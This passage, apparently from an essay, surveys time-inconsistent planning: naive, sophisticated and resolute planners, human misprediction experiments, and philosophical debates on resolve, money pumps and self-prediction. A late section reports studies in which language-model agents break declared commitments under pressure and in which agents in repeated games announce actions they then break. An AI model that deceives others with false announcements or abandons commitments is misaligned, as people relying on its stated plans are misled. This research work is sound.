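| Sophisticated | Saturday 2, missing a film worth 5 | Saturday 1, for a film worth 3 |
| Naive | Saturday 4, missing a film worth 13 | Saturday 3, for a film worth 8 |

Both planners count future losses at half their value when deciding when to write the report. The naive planner compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5, or 2.5, and waits. The next Saturday it compares 5 with half of 8, or 4, and waits again. On the third Saturday it compares 8 with half of 13, or 6.5, and waits again, so it misses the best film. The sophisticated planner works backwards. On Saturday 3 it would wait, because 8 is more than 6.5. Waiting on Saturday 2 would therefore mean a loss of 13 at the end, and half of that is more than 5, so it would write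 the report on Saturday 2. Knowing this, it can safely put the work off for one week.

With the coupon, the naive planner skips the films worth 3 and 5 on the first two Saturdays because it plans to see the best film, which feels like 6.5. On Saturday 3 it takes the film worth 8, since 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would make the same choice on Saturday 3. If it waited on Saturday 2, it would therefore get the film worth 8, which feels like 4 at that point, so it would take the film worth 5 instead. If it waited on Saturday 1, it would get that film worth 5, which feels like 2.5, so it takes the film worth 3.

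Both planners have the same preferences, so the sophisticated planner does not care more about the present than the naive one does. Yet it does worse, even by the standards of its first Saturday, when the film the naive planner ends up seeing is worth 8/2 = 4 and the mediocre film the sophisticated planner sees is worth 3. The naive planner waits two weeks because it is wrongly confident that it will keep waiting, and it would not have waited if it had predicted its later choices accurately.

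Losses can be large even when the bias is tiny. If no cost or reward exceeds some limit *X*, a planner can lose at most 2*X* through bad timing. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when costs are immediate, a naive planner's loss can come arbitrarily close to 2*X* however near β is to 1, while a sophisticated planner's worst loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. When rewards are immediate, the results for the two planners are swapped. Repeated small mistakes can add up when a naive planner keeps putting off a chore, or when a sophisticated planner reasons backwards about when to take a reward.

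Self-knowledge can still help with treats if acting now changes later choices. Suppose the planner must take two of three treats, worth 6, 11 and 21, with at most one per period. If it takes the 6, it will then take the 11, because 11 is more than half of 21. If it skips the 6, it must take the other two. The sophisticated planner skips the 6 and gets 32. The naive planner takes the 6, intending to wait for the 21, but then takes the 11 and gets 17.

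### Correct forecasts that lead to bad plans

A sophisticated planner can even pick an option that is plainly worse than another one available to it. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's cases, someone must do a thing once in three periods. Doing it in period 1 brings no reward and a delayed cost of 1. Period 2 brings an immediate reward of 5 and a delayed cost of 8, and period 3 a reward of 1 at no cost. With β = 1/2, the second self would act, since 5 − 4 is more than half of 1. The first self regards that as a loss of 1.5, so it acts at once and pays 1 for nothing, although a free reward was available in period 3. (Naive planners can end up with dominated choices too, by waiting for a later self who doesn't act.)

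Zhang (2023), in *Is a Sophisticated Agent Always a Wise One?*, constructs a sharper case, in which another plan is better than the sophisticated one for every self before the end. At each moment the planner chooses a number between −1 and 1. The cost at that moment is the number chosen, times the sum of all later numbers, times a weight that alternates between 1 and 6. The present self therefore wants to choose −1 if the later sum is positive and 1 if it is negative. The only plan that no self wants to change is to choose zero throughout, at a cost of zero.

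Under the better plan, the planner chooses 1 while the weight is 1 and −1 while the weight is 6. The stretches of low weight last longer, so the later numbers always add up to something positive. The planner loses a little during those stretches and gains more during the others. Zhang argues that two prisoners may betray each other for lack of trust, but that a person has no such reason to betray their own later selves. But in every stretch of low weight, the present self would gain by choosing −1 as well. The planner would therefore have to be resolute, keeping to the better plan even when it would prefer to leave it.

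### Measuring how wrong the self-model is

Most people probably know that they procrastinate but underestimate how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001), in *Choice and Procrastination*, model such a person with both β, their actual present-bias factor, and β̂, the factor they expect to have in future. A sophisticated planner has β̂ = β, a fully naive one has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive one has β < β̂ < 1. The gap between β̂ and β measures how wrong the person's self-model is. To find what the person will do, we solve the later choices backwards using β̂, then the present choice using β.

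In the lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) reworks the report example for different values of β̂, keeping the true β at 1/2.

| Believed bias β̂ | On Saturday 1, expects that if it waits it will write the report on | Writes it on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | Saturday 2 | Saturday 2 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | Saturday 3 | Saturday 1 |
| 0.625 to 1 | Saturday 2 | Saturday 4 |

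The planner does best here when its self-model is slightly wrong, and worst when the model is only a little more wrong. In the narrow middle band, the planner thinks it would skip the second Saturday and write the report on the third, and it acts now to avoid that long a delay.

For any one problem, a β̂ close enough to β produces the same behaviour as perfect self-knowledge, but no margin of error is small enough to guarantee this for all problems. For example, a planner with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.51 might have to do a chore in one of eleven periods, where the effort required starts at 1 and grows by 98% each period. Waiting one period makes the effort feel 0.99 times as large as doing the chore now, so the planner always prefers to wait once. It also believes that its next self, with a bias of 0.51, would see waiting as slightly worse than acting (about 1.01 times the effort) and would do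 the chore. But each next self also waits until the last period, when the chore takes about 926 times the original effort. A planner with β̂ = 0.5 exactly would do it in the first period.

### Worst cases over all tasks

To compare planners over every possible task, *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps. Each point is a stage of progress, each step has a cost, and the planner has to get from the start to the goal. At every point, a naive planner counts the next step at full cost and all later steps at β times their cost. It chooses the route with the lowest total, takes one step, and calculates again.

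In one of their networks, with β = 1/2, the lowest-cost route has steps costing 16, 2 and 2, for a total of 20. The alternative starts with a step costing 8, then splits into one branch with steps costing 8 and 8 and another with steps costing 2 and 16. At the start, these three routes seem to cost 18, 16 and 17. The naive planner therefore takes the step costing 8, intending to follow the 8-and-8 branch. After that step, the 8-and-8 branch seems to cost 12 and the other 10, so the planner switches, and its total cost is 26. A sophisticated planner would foresee the switch but still take the same route, because 17 is less than 18.

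On larger networks, the ratio of a naive planner's total effort to the least possible effort can grow exponentially with the number of points. Kleinberg and Oren show that any network where this ratio is very large must contain a big copy of one structure, which they take from the economist George Akerlof's story about a parcel he meant to send every day for months. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that a sophisticated planner never expends more than 1/β times the least possible effort, however large the network.

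A short induction shows why. Let *b* = 1/β, let *S*(*v*) be what the sophisticated planner will actually pay from point *v*, and let *C*\*(*v*) be the lowest possible cost from there. The planner moves to a point *w*, while the cheapest route goes through *w*\*. Then

$$S(v)\;\le\; b\,c(v,w)+S(w)\;\le\; b\,c(v,w^{*})+S(w^{*})\;\le\; b\,C^{*}(v)$$

The first inequality holds because *b* is at least 1. The second holds because the planner chose *w* to minimise this quantity, and the third follows from the assumption that the bound already holds from *w*\* onwards. The second inequality requires a correct forecast, since *S* has to be the cost the planner will actually incur.

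When a planner minimizes costs, overestimating its own bias therefore has a better worst case than underestimating it. A planner whose believed bias factor *b′* is above its true factor *b* incurs at most *b′* times the lowest possible cost, while one that underestimates its bias can incur exponentially more than the lowest. As with rollout, a planner that is pessimistic about itself has a guarantee, but this one applies only to costs. When the steps carry rewards instead, a naive planner always gets at least a fraction β of the best total, while a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small fraction.

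A sophisticated planner avoids starting projects that it won't finish. Suppose β = 1/2, so that later effort and rewards count for half, and a project takes 1 unit of effort in the first step and 4 in the second, followed by a prize of 7. A naive planner starts, because 1 + 2 is less than 3.5, but gives up at the second step, because 4 is more than 3.5. A sophisticated planner doesn't start. However, raising the prize can make a sophisticated planner refuse a project that it would have finished for a smaller prize. The bigger prize may tempt a later self to take a high-effort path that it would otherwise have avoided, and the earlier self, foreseeing this, doesn't start.

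### How well people foresee their own choices

Economists long assumed sophistication, partly because it fits their usual assumption that people hold correct beliefs. Tyson (2006), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, complains that assuming sophistication became standard practice simply because people called it standard. Savings plans with withdrawal penalties suggest that some people foresee their temptations, though Tyson points out that many such plans also come with tax breaks or employer contributions.

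In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier tracked the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, paying more than $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over their membership, they paid an average of about $600 more than they would have with the passes. In a separate survey, gym users expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice as often as members actually went.

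A sophisticated person might choose a flat gym fee because it makes each visit free and so more likely. Cancellations are harder to explain this way. Members on the monthly contract, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had signed up for a year. Those who did cancel waited more than two months, on average, after their last visit. People who believe they will cancel next month would be expected to behave this way. But the records don't include members' predictions, and people may also have overestimated how easily they would fit exercise into their week.

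Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin measured predictions directly in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Over several weeks, roughly a hundred participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, sometimes for immediate work and sometimes for work on a later date. They also predicted what they would choose when a later date arrived. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83. Their predictions implied a β̂ close to 1, so on average they hardly foresaw the change.

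Even with a seemingly mild bias of β = 0.83, someone with a β̂ of 1 will keep putting off a chore that takes up to 20% more effort each period, as long as the payoff stays the same. The experiment used small, repeated decisions about a single kind of work, so its figures may not apply to decisions about savings or health.

### Discounting for learning agents

Reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem, because its standard discount factor γ is exponential. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter asked what else would do in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2014). They allow an agent's weights to change with its age, and write *d*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>*k*</sup> for the weight that an agent of age *k* puts on the reward at time *t*. Its preferences stay consistent exactly when

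$$d^{\,k}_{t}=\alpha_k\,d^{\,1}_{t}\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

for some positive number α<sub>*k*</sub>. Each later set of weights has to be the original one, rescaled. Tyson gives the same condition for savers. Exponential discounting is the only kind that meets it with weights that depend on delay alone, but weights tied to fixed dates can meet it in other ways. An agent could give the reward at time *t* a weight of 1/*t*². At age *k*, about half of its remaining weight then falls within the next *k* steps, so it looks further ahead as it gets older and never reverses a preference.

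A moving window violates the condition. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to rewards at the present step and the next four, and ignores later ones. It can claim a pot once, and the pot is worth *t* points at step *t*. At step 1 a naive agent plans to claim it at step 5, at step 2 it plans to claim it at step 6, and so on, so it never claims the pot. If its window had stayed fixed on the first five steps, it would have claimed the pot at step 5 and collected 5 points.

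Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent that discounts inconsistently but knows its own discount weights always has a policy that none of its later selves would want to depart from. For the pot, one such policy is to claim it at step 5 or, failing that, at step 10, 15 and so on. At step 5 the next planned claim, at step 10, lies just outside the window, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Claiming at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on is also such a policy, but it earns 1 point instead of 5. Backward induction can't choose between the two because there is no last step to start from.

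## Resolute choice and keeping to a plan

A resolute planner adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when its later preferences favour leaving it. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice in 1990 as an alternative to sophistication, in which a planner takes its later preferences as given and plans around them. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an example that shows why the difference matters.

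A woman on a coffee break can watch no episodes of a TV show, one, or two. Before the break, she most wants to watch one, which would make the break interesting and still let her finish her work. Watching none would be dull, and she ranks watching two last because she wouldn't finish her work. But after one episode, she most wants to watch another. After the second, she returns to her original ranking and wishes she had stopped after one.

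| Planner | Expects that after one episode it will | Episodes watched | Rank of this result before the break | After one episode | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stop | Two | Worst | Best | Worst |
| Sophisticated | Watch another | None | Second | Worst | Second |
| Resolute | Stop, as planned | One | Best | Second | Best |

The sophisticated planner sees that one episode would lead to two, so it doesn't start. The resolute planner has the same preferences but turns the TV off after one.

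McClennen's idea can be read in two ways. The viewer may still want the second episode and turn the TV off anyway, in which case resolve is the ability to act against her current preference. Or the plan may change what she wants, so that she prefers to stop because she planned to, though without a plan she would have preferred a second episode. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* finds both ideas in McClennen: a later self whose ranking contradicts the earlier self's, and a rule that shapes later preferences. The viewer's reaction would distinguish the two readings if the second episode started by itself and she couldn't stop it. She would be pleased if she still wanted to watch it, and annoyed if she had come to prefer stopping.

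### The argument for resolve, and its price

At every point, the viewer prefers watching one episode to watching none. So by her own preferences, she does better as a resolute planner, who watches one, than as a sophisticated planner, who watches none. If the rational way of choosing is the one that does better by the agent's own preferences, she should resolve to stop after one episode and then do so.

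In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek disputes the premise that success makes a way of choosing rational. He draws on David Velleman's objection that picking a way of choosing for its success is itself a choice, so the argument already assumes some standard for choosing well. Verbeek concludes that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning can each be rational in some circumstances.

McClennen himself set out three requirements that a planner would ideally meet:

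- **Dynamic consistency:** a plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable while the agent carries it out.
- **Same outcome in one choice or several:** if the viewer could set the TV in advance to play none, one or two episodes, she would set it to one, so she should also end up with one when she decides as she goes.
- **Separability:** the rest of a plan is acceptable only if the agent would adopt it as a brand-new plan from that point.

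An agent with stable, consistent preferences can meet all three conditions, but the viewer can't. The naive planner violates dynamic consistency, the sophisticated planner gets a different outcome from making several choices than from making one, and the resolute planner gives up separability.

The main objection to resolute choice is that separability seems hard to give up. After the first episode, the viewer can stop or watch another, and she prefers to watch another. Her earlier plan doesn't change what either option will bring, so it is unclear why it should count. Backward induction also relies on separability, because the value it assigns to each situation doesn't depend on what the agent had planned before reaching it. A programmer could get around this by including the current plan in the description of the situation, but that wouldn't show that the plan deserves any weight.

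### Three replies

The philosopher David Gauthier replied that we should judge ways of deliberating, and judge single actions by whether the best one recommends them. Someone about to carry out a resolution should ask whether she would have been better off not making it. Without a resolution, the viewer would have made the sophisticated choice and watched nothing. Even while she wants a second episode, she prefers watching one to watching none, so she should stop after the first.

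Gauthier developed this test for a case from David Hume, in which two farmers could help each other with the harvest. The farmer whose crop ripens first gets help only if his neighbour believes he will return it. If he helps only when it benefits him at the time, he won't return the favour, and both farmers harvest alone.

Thoma accepts that the farmers' constant preferences provide a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating, but the viewer's preferences don't provide one. After the first episode, she ranks two episodes above one, so by her preferences at that moment, the best way of deliberating is one that lets her continue. Gauthier later pointed out that she would still want to stop after one episode on other days. But a rule that makes an exception only for today would suit her even better.

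McClennen's reply is that the earlier and later selves can cooperate, since both prefer one episode to none. Thoma answers that if they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. If they are the same person, she has changed her mind, and there is no reason to impose on her a deal she no longer wants. Thoma suspects that resisting temptation seems rational because the passing preference misrepresents what the viewer has wanted all along. In that case she should stop simply because stopping serves her desires, and the special arguments for resolve are unnecessary. (They might still help if her desires support both rankings equally well, since sticking to either would save her from a dull break.)

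Michael Bratman starts from the usefulness of plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he says that people have limited resources and need to coordinate, and that their intentions should resist reconsideration, often through habit. For temptation he adds a no-regret condition. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state it in two parts, both of which the viewer meets: at the plan's end, the person would be glad to have kept to it, and would regret it if she hadn't.

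This reply is more compatible with separability than Gauthier's, because it appeals to regret that still lies ahead. But later regret isn't always a good guide. Thoma mentions a woman who resolves to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her preference at that moment may better reflect what she cares about, even if she regrets it later. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, so his condition has exceptions.

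### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's billionaire pays a person for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not she drinks it. The rules exclude hypnotists and side bets. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) quotes a passage in which the person is also free to change her mind once she has the money.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen hold that she should drink. Someone who will follow through can form the intention and get the money, and a million dollars with a day of illness is better than neither. Bratman's condition suggests that she should not drink. After drinking, she would be ill for a day and no richer than if she had poured the toxin away, so she would hardly be glad to have kept to the plan.

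Many people who accept resolve against temptation reject it in the toxin case. Yet Gauthier's argument is stronger there, because the person's preferences never change and so provide a fixed standard, which the TV viewer lacks. If people accepted resolve because resolute agents do better, they should be at least as willing to drink the toxin as to turn off the TV. Their reluctance fits Thoma's diagnosis better. They probably accept resolve against temptation because they think a passing preference is a poor guide to what someone wants.

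### How resolutions hold, and whether they are needed

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) describes Richard Holton's account of how a person might keep a resolution. On this account, temptation usually works by changing people's judgement about what is best. A resolution to watch only one episode therefore combines an intention to stop after it with an intention not to reconsider stopping. Keeping the resolution takes willpower, which Holton regards as a skill or faculty that grows with exercise and runs down with overuse.

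Liberman objects that temptation affects both intentions equally. If the viewer seems to have a strong reason to watch another episode, and can rationally do so only by reconsidering her plan, she seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider. Liberman would replace the intention not to reconsider with a desire not to, which she argues is less vulnerable to this problem.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve matters most in keeping to a plan. They imagine someone who takes a break from an urgent memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never determines whether she finishes, but enough of them will leave the memo unfinished. She has to stop in time, but not at a moment she chose in advance. On their view, she only needs to pass up what would be best at the moment often enough to get the memo written. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues more generally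 that theories of rationality should give intentions a much smaller role and actions a larger one.

This works well for projects made up of many small choices. It doesn't settle the TV example as Thoma sets it up, where one more choice ruins the afternoon's work. But real coffee breaks may be more like the memo, since people can stop watching an episode partway through.

### Commitment from outside, and money pumps

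Ulysses, tied to the mast, had no later choice to make, so he didn't rely on resolve. Other commitments, such as a pension scheme that charges for withdrawals or a promise to a friend, leave the agent able to abandon the plan but make doing so less attractive. Both kinds of commitment are consistent with separability, because at each point the agent still picks the option it prefers from those that remain.

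The viewer who refuses to start the first episode is also committing herself, but her break is dull. If she is a sophisticated planner, she would pay up to the difference in value between an interesting break and a dull one for a timer that switched the TV off after one episode. If she were resolute, she could stop after one episode without buying the timer.

Resolve can also protect an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap. She starts with C and $100, swaps to B, then to A, then back to C, and has $97 left. Foresight stops this "money pump" if the seller leaves for good at the first refusal. She sees that swapping B for A would lead her to swap A for C, so she keeps B and has $99.

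A more persistent seller can still exploit her. Suppose the seller visits three times, whether or not she accepts, and always offers the computer she prefers to her current one. She will accept on the last visit. On the second visit, she will therefore end up one step further round the circle if she refuses and two steps further if she accepts. She prefers the extra step even at the cost of a dollar, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies on the first visit, so she swaps three times and ends up with C and $97, even though she predicts her later choices perfectly. The encyclopedia credits Wlodek Rabinowicz and Tom Dougherty with money pumps that work against foresighted agents. A resolute planner wouldn't adopt a plan that ends with C and $97 when it could keep C and $100, but it would have to refuse swaps that it wants.

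A similar debate concerns artificial agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent might have no preference between B and A, or between B and A+, a slightly better version of A. It could then swap A+ for B and B for A, and end up worse off. Elliott Thornley's proposal for building an AI that lets people shut it down relies on incomplete preferences, and John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that these lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that they need not. For example, an agent can remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything worse than one of them. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. But remembering past options conflicts with separability, so the dispute over money-pump arguments, which Johan Gustafsson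 defended in depth in 2022, is partly about whether a rational agent may take its past choices into account. Letting past choices settle later ones also raises a practical worry for Thornley's proposal, because the agent may end up acting as if its preferences were complete.

### A forecast of compliance

A resolute planner still has to predict whether it will keep to its plan. Suppose that, before the break, the viewer values watching one episode at 10, none at 6 and two at 0. If she keeps a resolution to stop after one episode with probability *q*, starting the first is worth 10*q*, so she should start only if *q* is above 0.6. If she assumes that she will stop and then doesn't, she watches both episodes, as the naive planner does. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls psychological feasibility the fundamental problem with resolute choice.

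So people who resolve to follow a plan stop expecting to abandon it and expect to keep to it. For Hinchman (2017), this expectation is part of intending itself, because committing to an action involves expecting that one's later self will be "swept along". The expectation can also affect what people do. On Holton's account, people who foresee giving in often change their judgement to avoid the discomfort of expecting to do what they think is wrong, and this change makes them more likely to give in. Optimism about following through can likewise help people do so. In the toxin puzzle, someone who fears that taking the million and not drinking would bring bad luck may expect to drink, and so manage to form the intention.

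A resolute planner can predict its later actions with a much less detailed model of itself than a sophisticated planner needs. The sophisticated planner has to work out what it will prefer at every later choice, while the resolute planner can read its later actions off the plan and only needs to know how reliably it keeps plans of that kind.

### How often language-model agents keep to their plans

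Over a single step, language models almost always do what they say they will. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared models' stated decisions with their actions. When the models marked each decision with an explicit tag, the two differed in 0.7% of cases for Anthropic's Haiku and 1.8% for Google's Flash-Lite. Software that searched free text for the decision had put the figures at 26% and 22%, mostly because it misread the text.

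Models keep to longer plans less often. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as keeping to the plan if every step that the checking software could score happened in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. On three benchmarks, 12–45% of runs passed, and on the fourth, WebArena, 42–68% did. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the models kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. The check is noisy and agreed only modestly with human annotators, though the annotators agreed with each other about as little.

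Frontier models do much better on a looser measure. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that built browser games from scratch, a job that took about a thousand model calls on average. A language model judged whether sampled operations followed the agent's initial plan. In the last quarter of the largest tasks, 91% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled operations did, compared with 99% of Kimi K3's and 100% of GPT-6 Astra's. Nearly all the departures still served the goal, and they typically involved features approved after the agent wrote the plan.

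These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones from whole runs, because an agent with an independent 91% chance of keeping to each of ten steps will keep to all ten in only about 39% of runs.

Keeping to a plan also doesn't guarantee success. Oota and colleagues tested programs that enforced the plan from outside. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, success rose from 48% when the plan was only in view to 56% when a program enforced a fixed plan. A program that divided the task into subgoals and handed them to separate workers reached 84%, so most of the total gain came from organising the work better. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents mostly worked from plans the researchers gave them. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success, but a bad plan led to worse results than no plan.

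An agent's stated commitment is little help in predicting which plans it will keep. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents declared strong or absolute commitment in every run, but broke it under pressure in about 3–6% of runs. Their declarations were no weaker in those runs than in the others.

Private plans can be more informative than public statements. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the broken announcements already differed from the private plan. But in a game where one player must volunteer to accept a lower payoff or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements differed from its private plan.

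The rate of broken announcements also varied between games. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and 15% in one where the reward depended on the lowest effort made by any player. A forecast of compliance based on either game would have been badly wrong for the other.

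## Whether one's own later choice is to be predicted or decided

A sophisticated planner plans around its own future lapses as it would around bad weather. But the lapses are its own doing, and philosophers disagree about whether they can excuse it from starting on the best plan. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student gets no offer. She is able to write it, but she wouldn't write it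 if she agreed.

Actualists hold that an agent ought to do whatever would turn out best, given what she would go on to do, so the professor should decline. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over her life, so the professor should agree and then write the review. Both sides accept that she can write it, but they disagree about whether that counts in favour of agreeing today, given that she won't.

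### The case against each view

Following possibilism can lead to the worst result. If the professor does what it requires today and agrees, the student ends up with no offer, and the verdict would be the same if the student's life were at stake. By the same reasoning, a nervous flyer should buy a plane ticket that he won't use, which Christopher Woodard finds hard to believe. A friend who knew the professor's habits would also tell her to decline. Possibilists answer that the best advice is sometimes false. Fred Feldman's example is a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him, so nobody should tell him to turn right when lives depend on his turning right. Possibilists add that the professor has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write the review. But then they concede most of what she needs to know, since the condition holds when she answers the student.

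Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could refrain on both days.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, try to soften this. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they accept that the professor ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. The first holds when comparing her two possible answers to the student, and the second when comparing whole courses of action. She can't do both, but she can still avoid doing wrong. If she said yes and wrote the review, it would be false that she wouldn't write it, so she would have had no duty to say no. Oddly, this means that she ought to agree and write, although it isn't true that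 she ought to agree. The theory also doesn't specify which comparison she should use while the student waits for an answer.

Douglas Portmore's securitism limits an agent's options to what she can settle now. *What Are Our Options?* counts only "scrupulously securable" acts as options, which are roughly the acts an agent would perform if she now had certain intentions, along with beliefs and desires that she may permissibly have. If nothing the professor could intend today would get the review written, she should decline. But suppose that if she agreed, her promise would be false, though if she decided today to agree and write, she would follow through. Then she should agree, whereas simple actualism still implies that she should decline. An agent capable of resolute choice has more options by this standard, because its resolutions last.

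But securitism also tells the murderer to kill one person now if nothing he could intend today would prevent tomorrow's killings. Vessel (2016) criticizes the view in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*. Securitism's verdicts can also change over time, as in a case adapted from Jacob Ross. Kidnappers will corrupt Sally over the next five years. Today she can ensure that she will then kill one person rather than two, but not that she will kill nobody. When the time comes, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. Securitism therefore accepts a plan today that includes one killing, but forbids that killing when the time comes.

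Actualists and securitists seem to have the stronger argument about what to do today. Possibilism is appealing in large part because the professor is at fault for being someone who wouldn't write the review. Declining doesn't change that, but the student still needs a job. The professor needs to know whether deciding now to write the review would get it written. If it would, she can treat the writing as part of her choice, and otherwise she has to forecast it.

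The debate usually assumes there is a fact about what she would do. If there is only a probability that she would write the review, and a second-rate offer is halfway in value between no offer and a first-rate one, she should agree when that probability is above 50%, the same threshold as for the student with the essay. *Probabilism* develops a position for agents whose free choices are still open.

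### Forecasting a choice while making it

Smith also found a case in which an agent goes wrong by taking her present conduct as given. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She ought to stay in her lane and not accelerate, but she is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt the traffic. Given that she will change lanes, she ought to accelerate, because that would disrupt the traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she ought to stay in her lane. If she does both, she drives into the truck. Smith concluded that an agent shouldn't hold fixed what she is freely doing at that moment.

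Some philosophers go further and say that an agent who is making a choice can't even have a probability for what she will choose. They call this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended it, and Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, maintains that nobody can coherently do both at once. One of their arguments, which Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, sets out and disputes, is about betting:

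1. To have a probability for something is to have a betting rate, meaning odds at which one would bet on it.
2. A person has a betting rate only if her willingness to bet depends on the odds.
3. If the bet is about what she is now choosing, she can win it by choosing accordingly. Her willingness to bet then depends on how much she stands to gain and how much she likes the option anyway.
4. So she has no betting rate for her present choice, and no probability either.

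Suppose the student is deciding on Saturday whether to revise, and staying in bed is worth £3 more to her than revising. Someone offers her a £6 ticket that pays £10 if she revises. She buys it, revises and comes out £1 ahead. A 60p ticket that pays £1 has the same odds, but she refuses it because a gain of 40p wouldn't make up for the £3 she would lose by revising.

The third premise is true of her, but the link between probabilities and betting rates looks weak. Suppose her flatmate could bet on her revising and then drag her out of bed. His willingness to bet would depend on whether the winnings were worth the trouble, but he can still have an opinion about whether she will revise. The offer of a bet changes the situation he has an opinion about. Rabinowicz concludes that someone can deliberate about what to do and still predict what she will do.

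Spohn and Levi also argue that a probability for one's present choice would be useless in making it. James Joyce agrees that this probability should play no part in weighing the options, since "I'm likely to do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. But he still allows people to assign probabilities to their choices while deliberating. He treats intentions as beliefs that help make themselves true, and describes deliberation as revising these beliefs step by step.

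In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the thesis that people can't assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife worrying either. It also seems odd that onlookers could assign probabilities to his choice when he can't, since he usually has better evidence than they do.

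Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, then learns something important and spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75% during that time, and her opinion on whether he will strike again is equally unsettled. As for the better evidence, they draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of self-knowledge. When someone asks herself what she is going to do now, she normally considers what to do and learns the answer by deciding. While she does this, she can't also treat the question as one about the habits of a person who happens to be her.

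Liu and Price concede that the thesis fails if its terms are read loosely enough, since an agent could keep a record of an earlier estimate or carry a phone that predicts her choices. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a probability. All sides can still accept Joyce's point that a forecast of one's present choice is no reason for making it.

An agent can still forecast its later choices. In another of Liu and Price's examples, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast today, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His answer about today is a decision, so she can charge him for the toast. His answer about tomorrow is only a forecast, so she can't charge him for it, though she can complain if his forecasts keep turning out wrong. Similarly, the student can reason on Friday that she shouldn't ask for an extension because she probably won't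 revise. On Saturday, she can't sensibly use that forecast as a reason not to revise. Rollout likewise chooses the present action and predicts later ones. Such forecasts have logical limits. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that a free agent's choice isn't always predictable, even when the agent doesn't choose at random and the predictor has full information about it.

Berislav Marušić, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), challenges this division for promises and resolutions that are hard to keep. Most people who try to give up smoking relapse. Someone who promises her family that she will quit may know this, but it seems insincere to promise if she believes she will probably fail. Marušić argues that if quitting is up to her, she can rationally believe that she will do it because of her reasons for quitting, even against the evidence. He thinks she would be evading the decision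 if she treated it as a prediction to be made from relapse rates.

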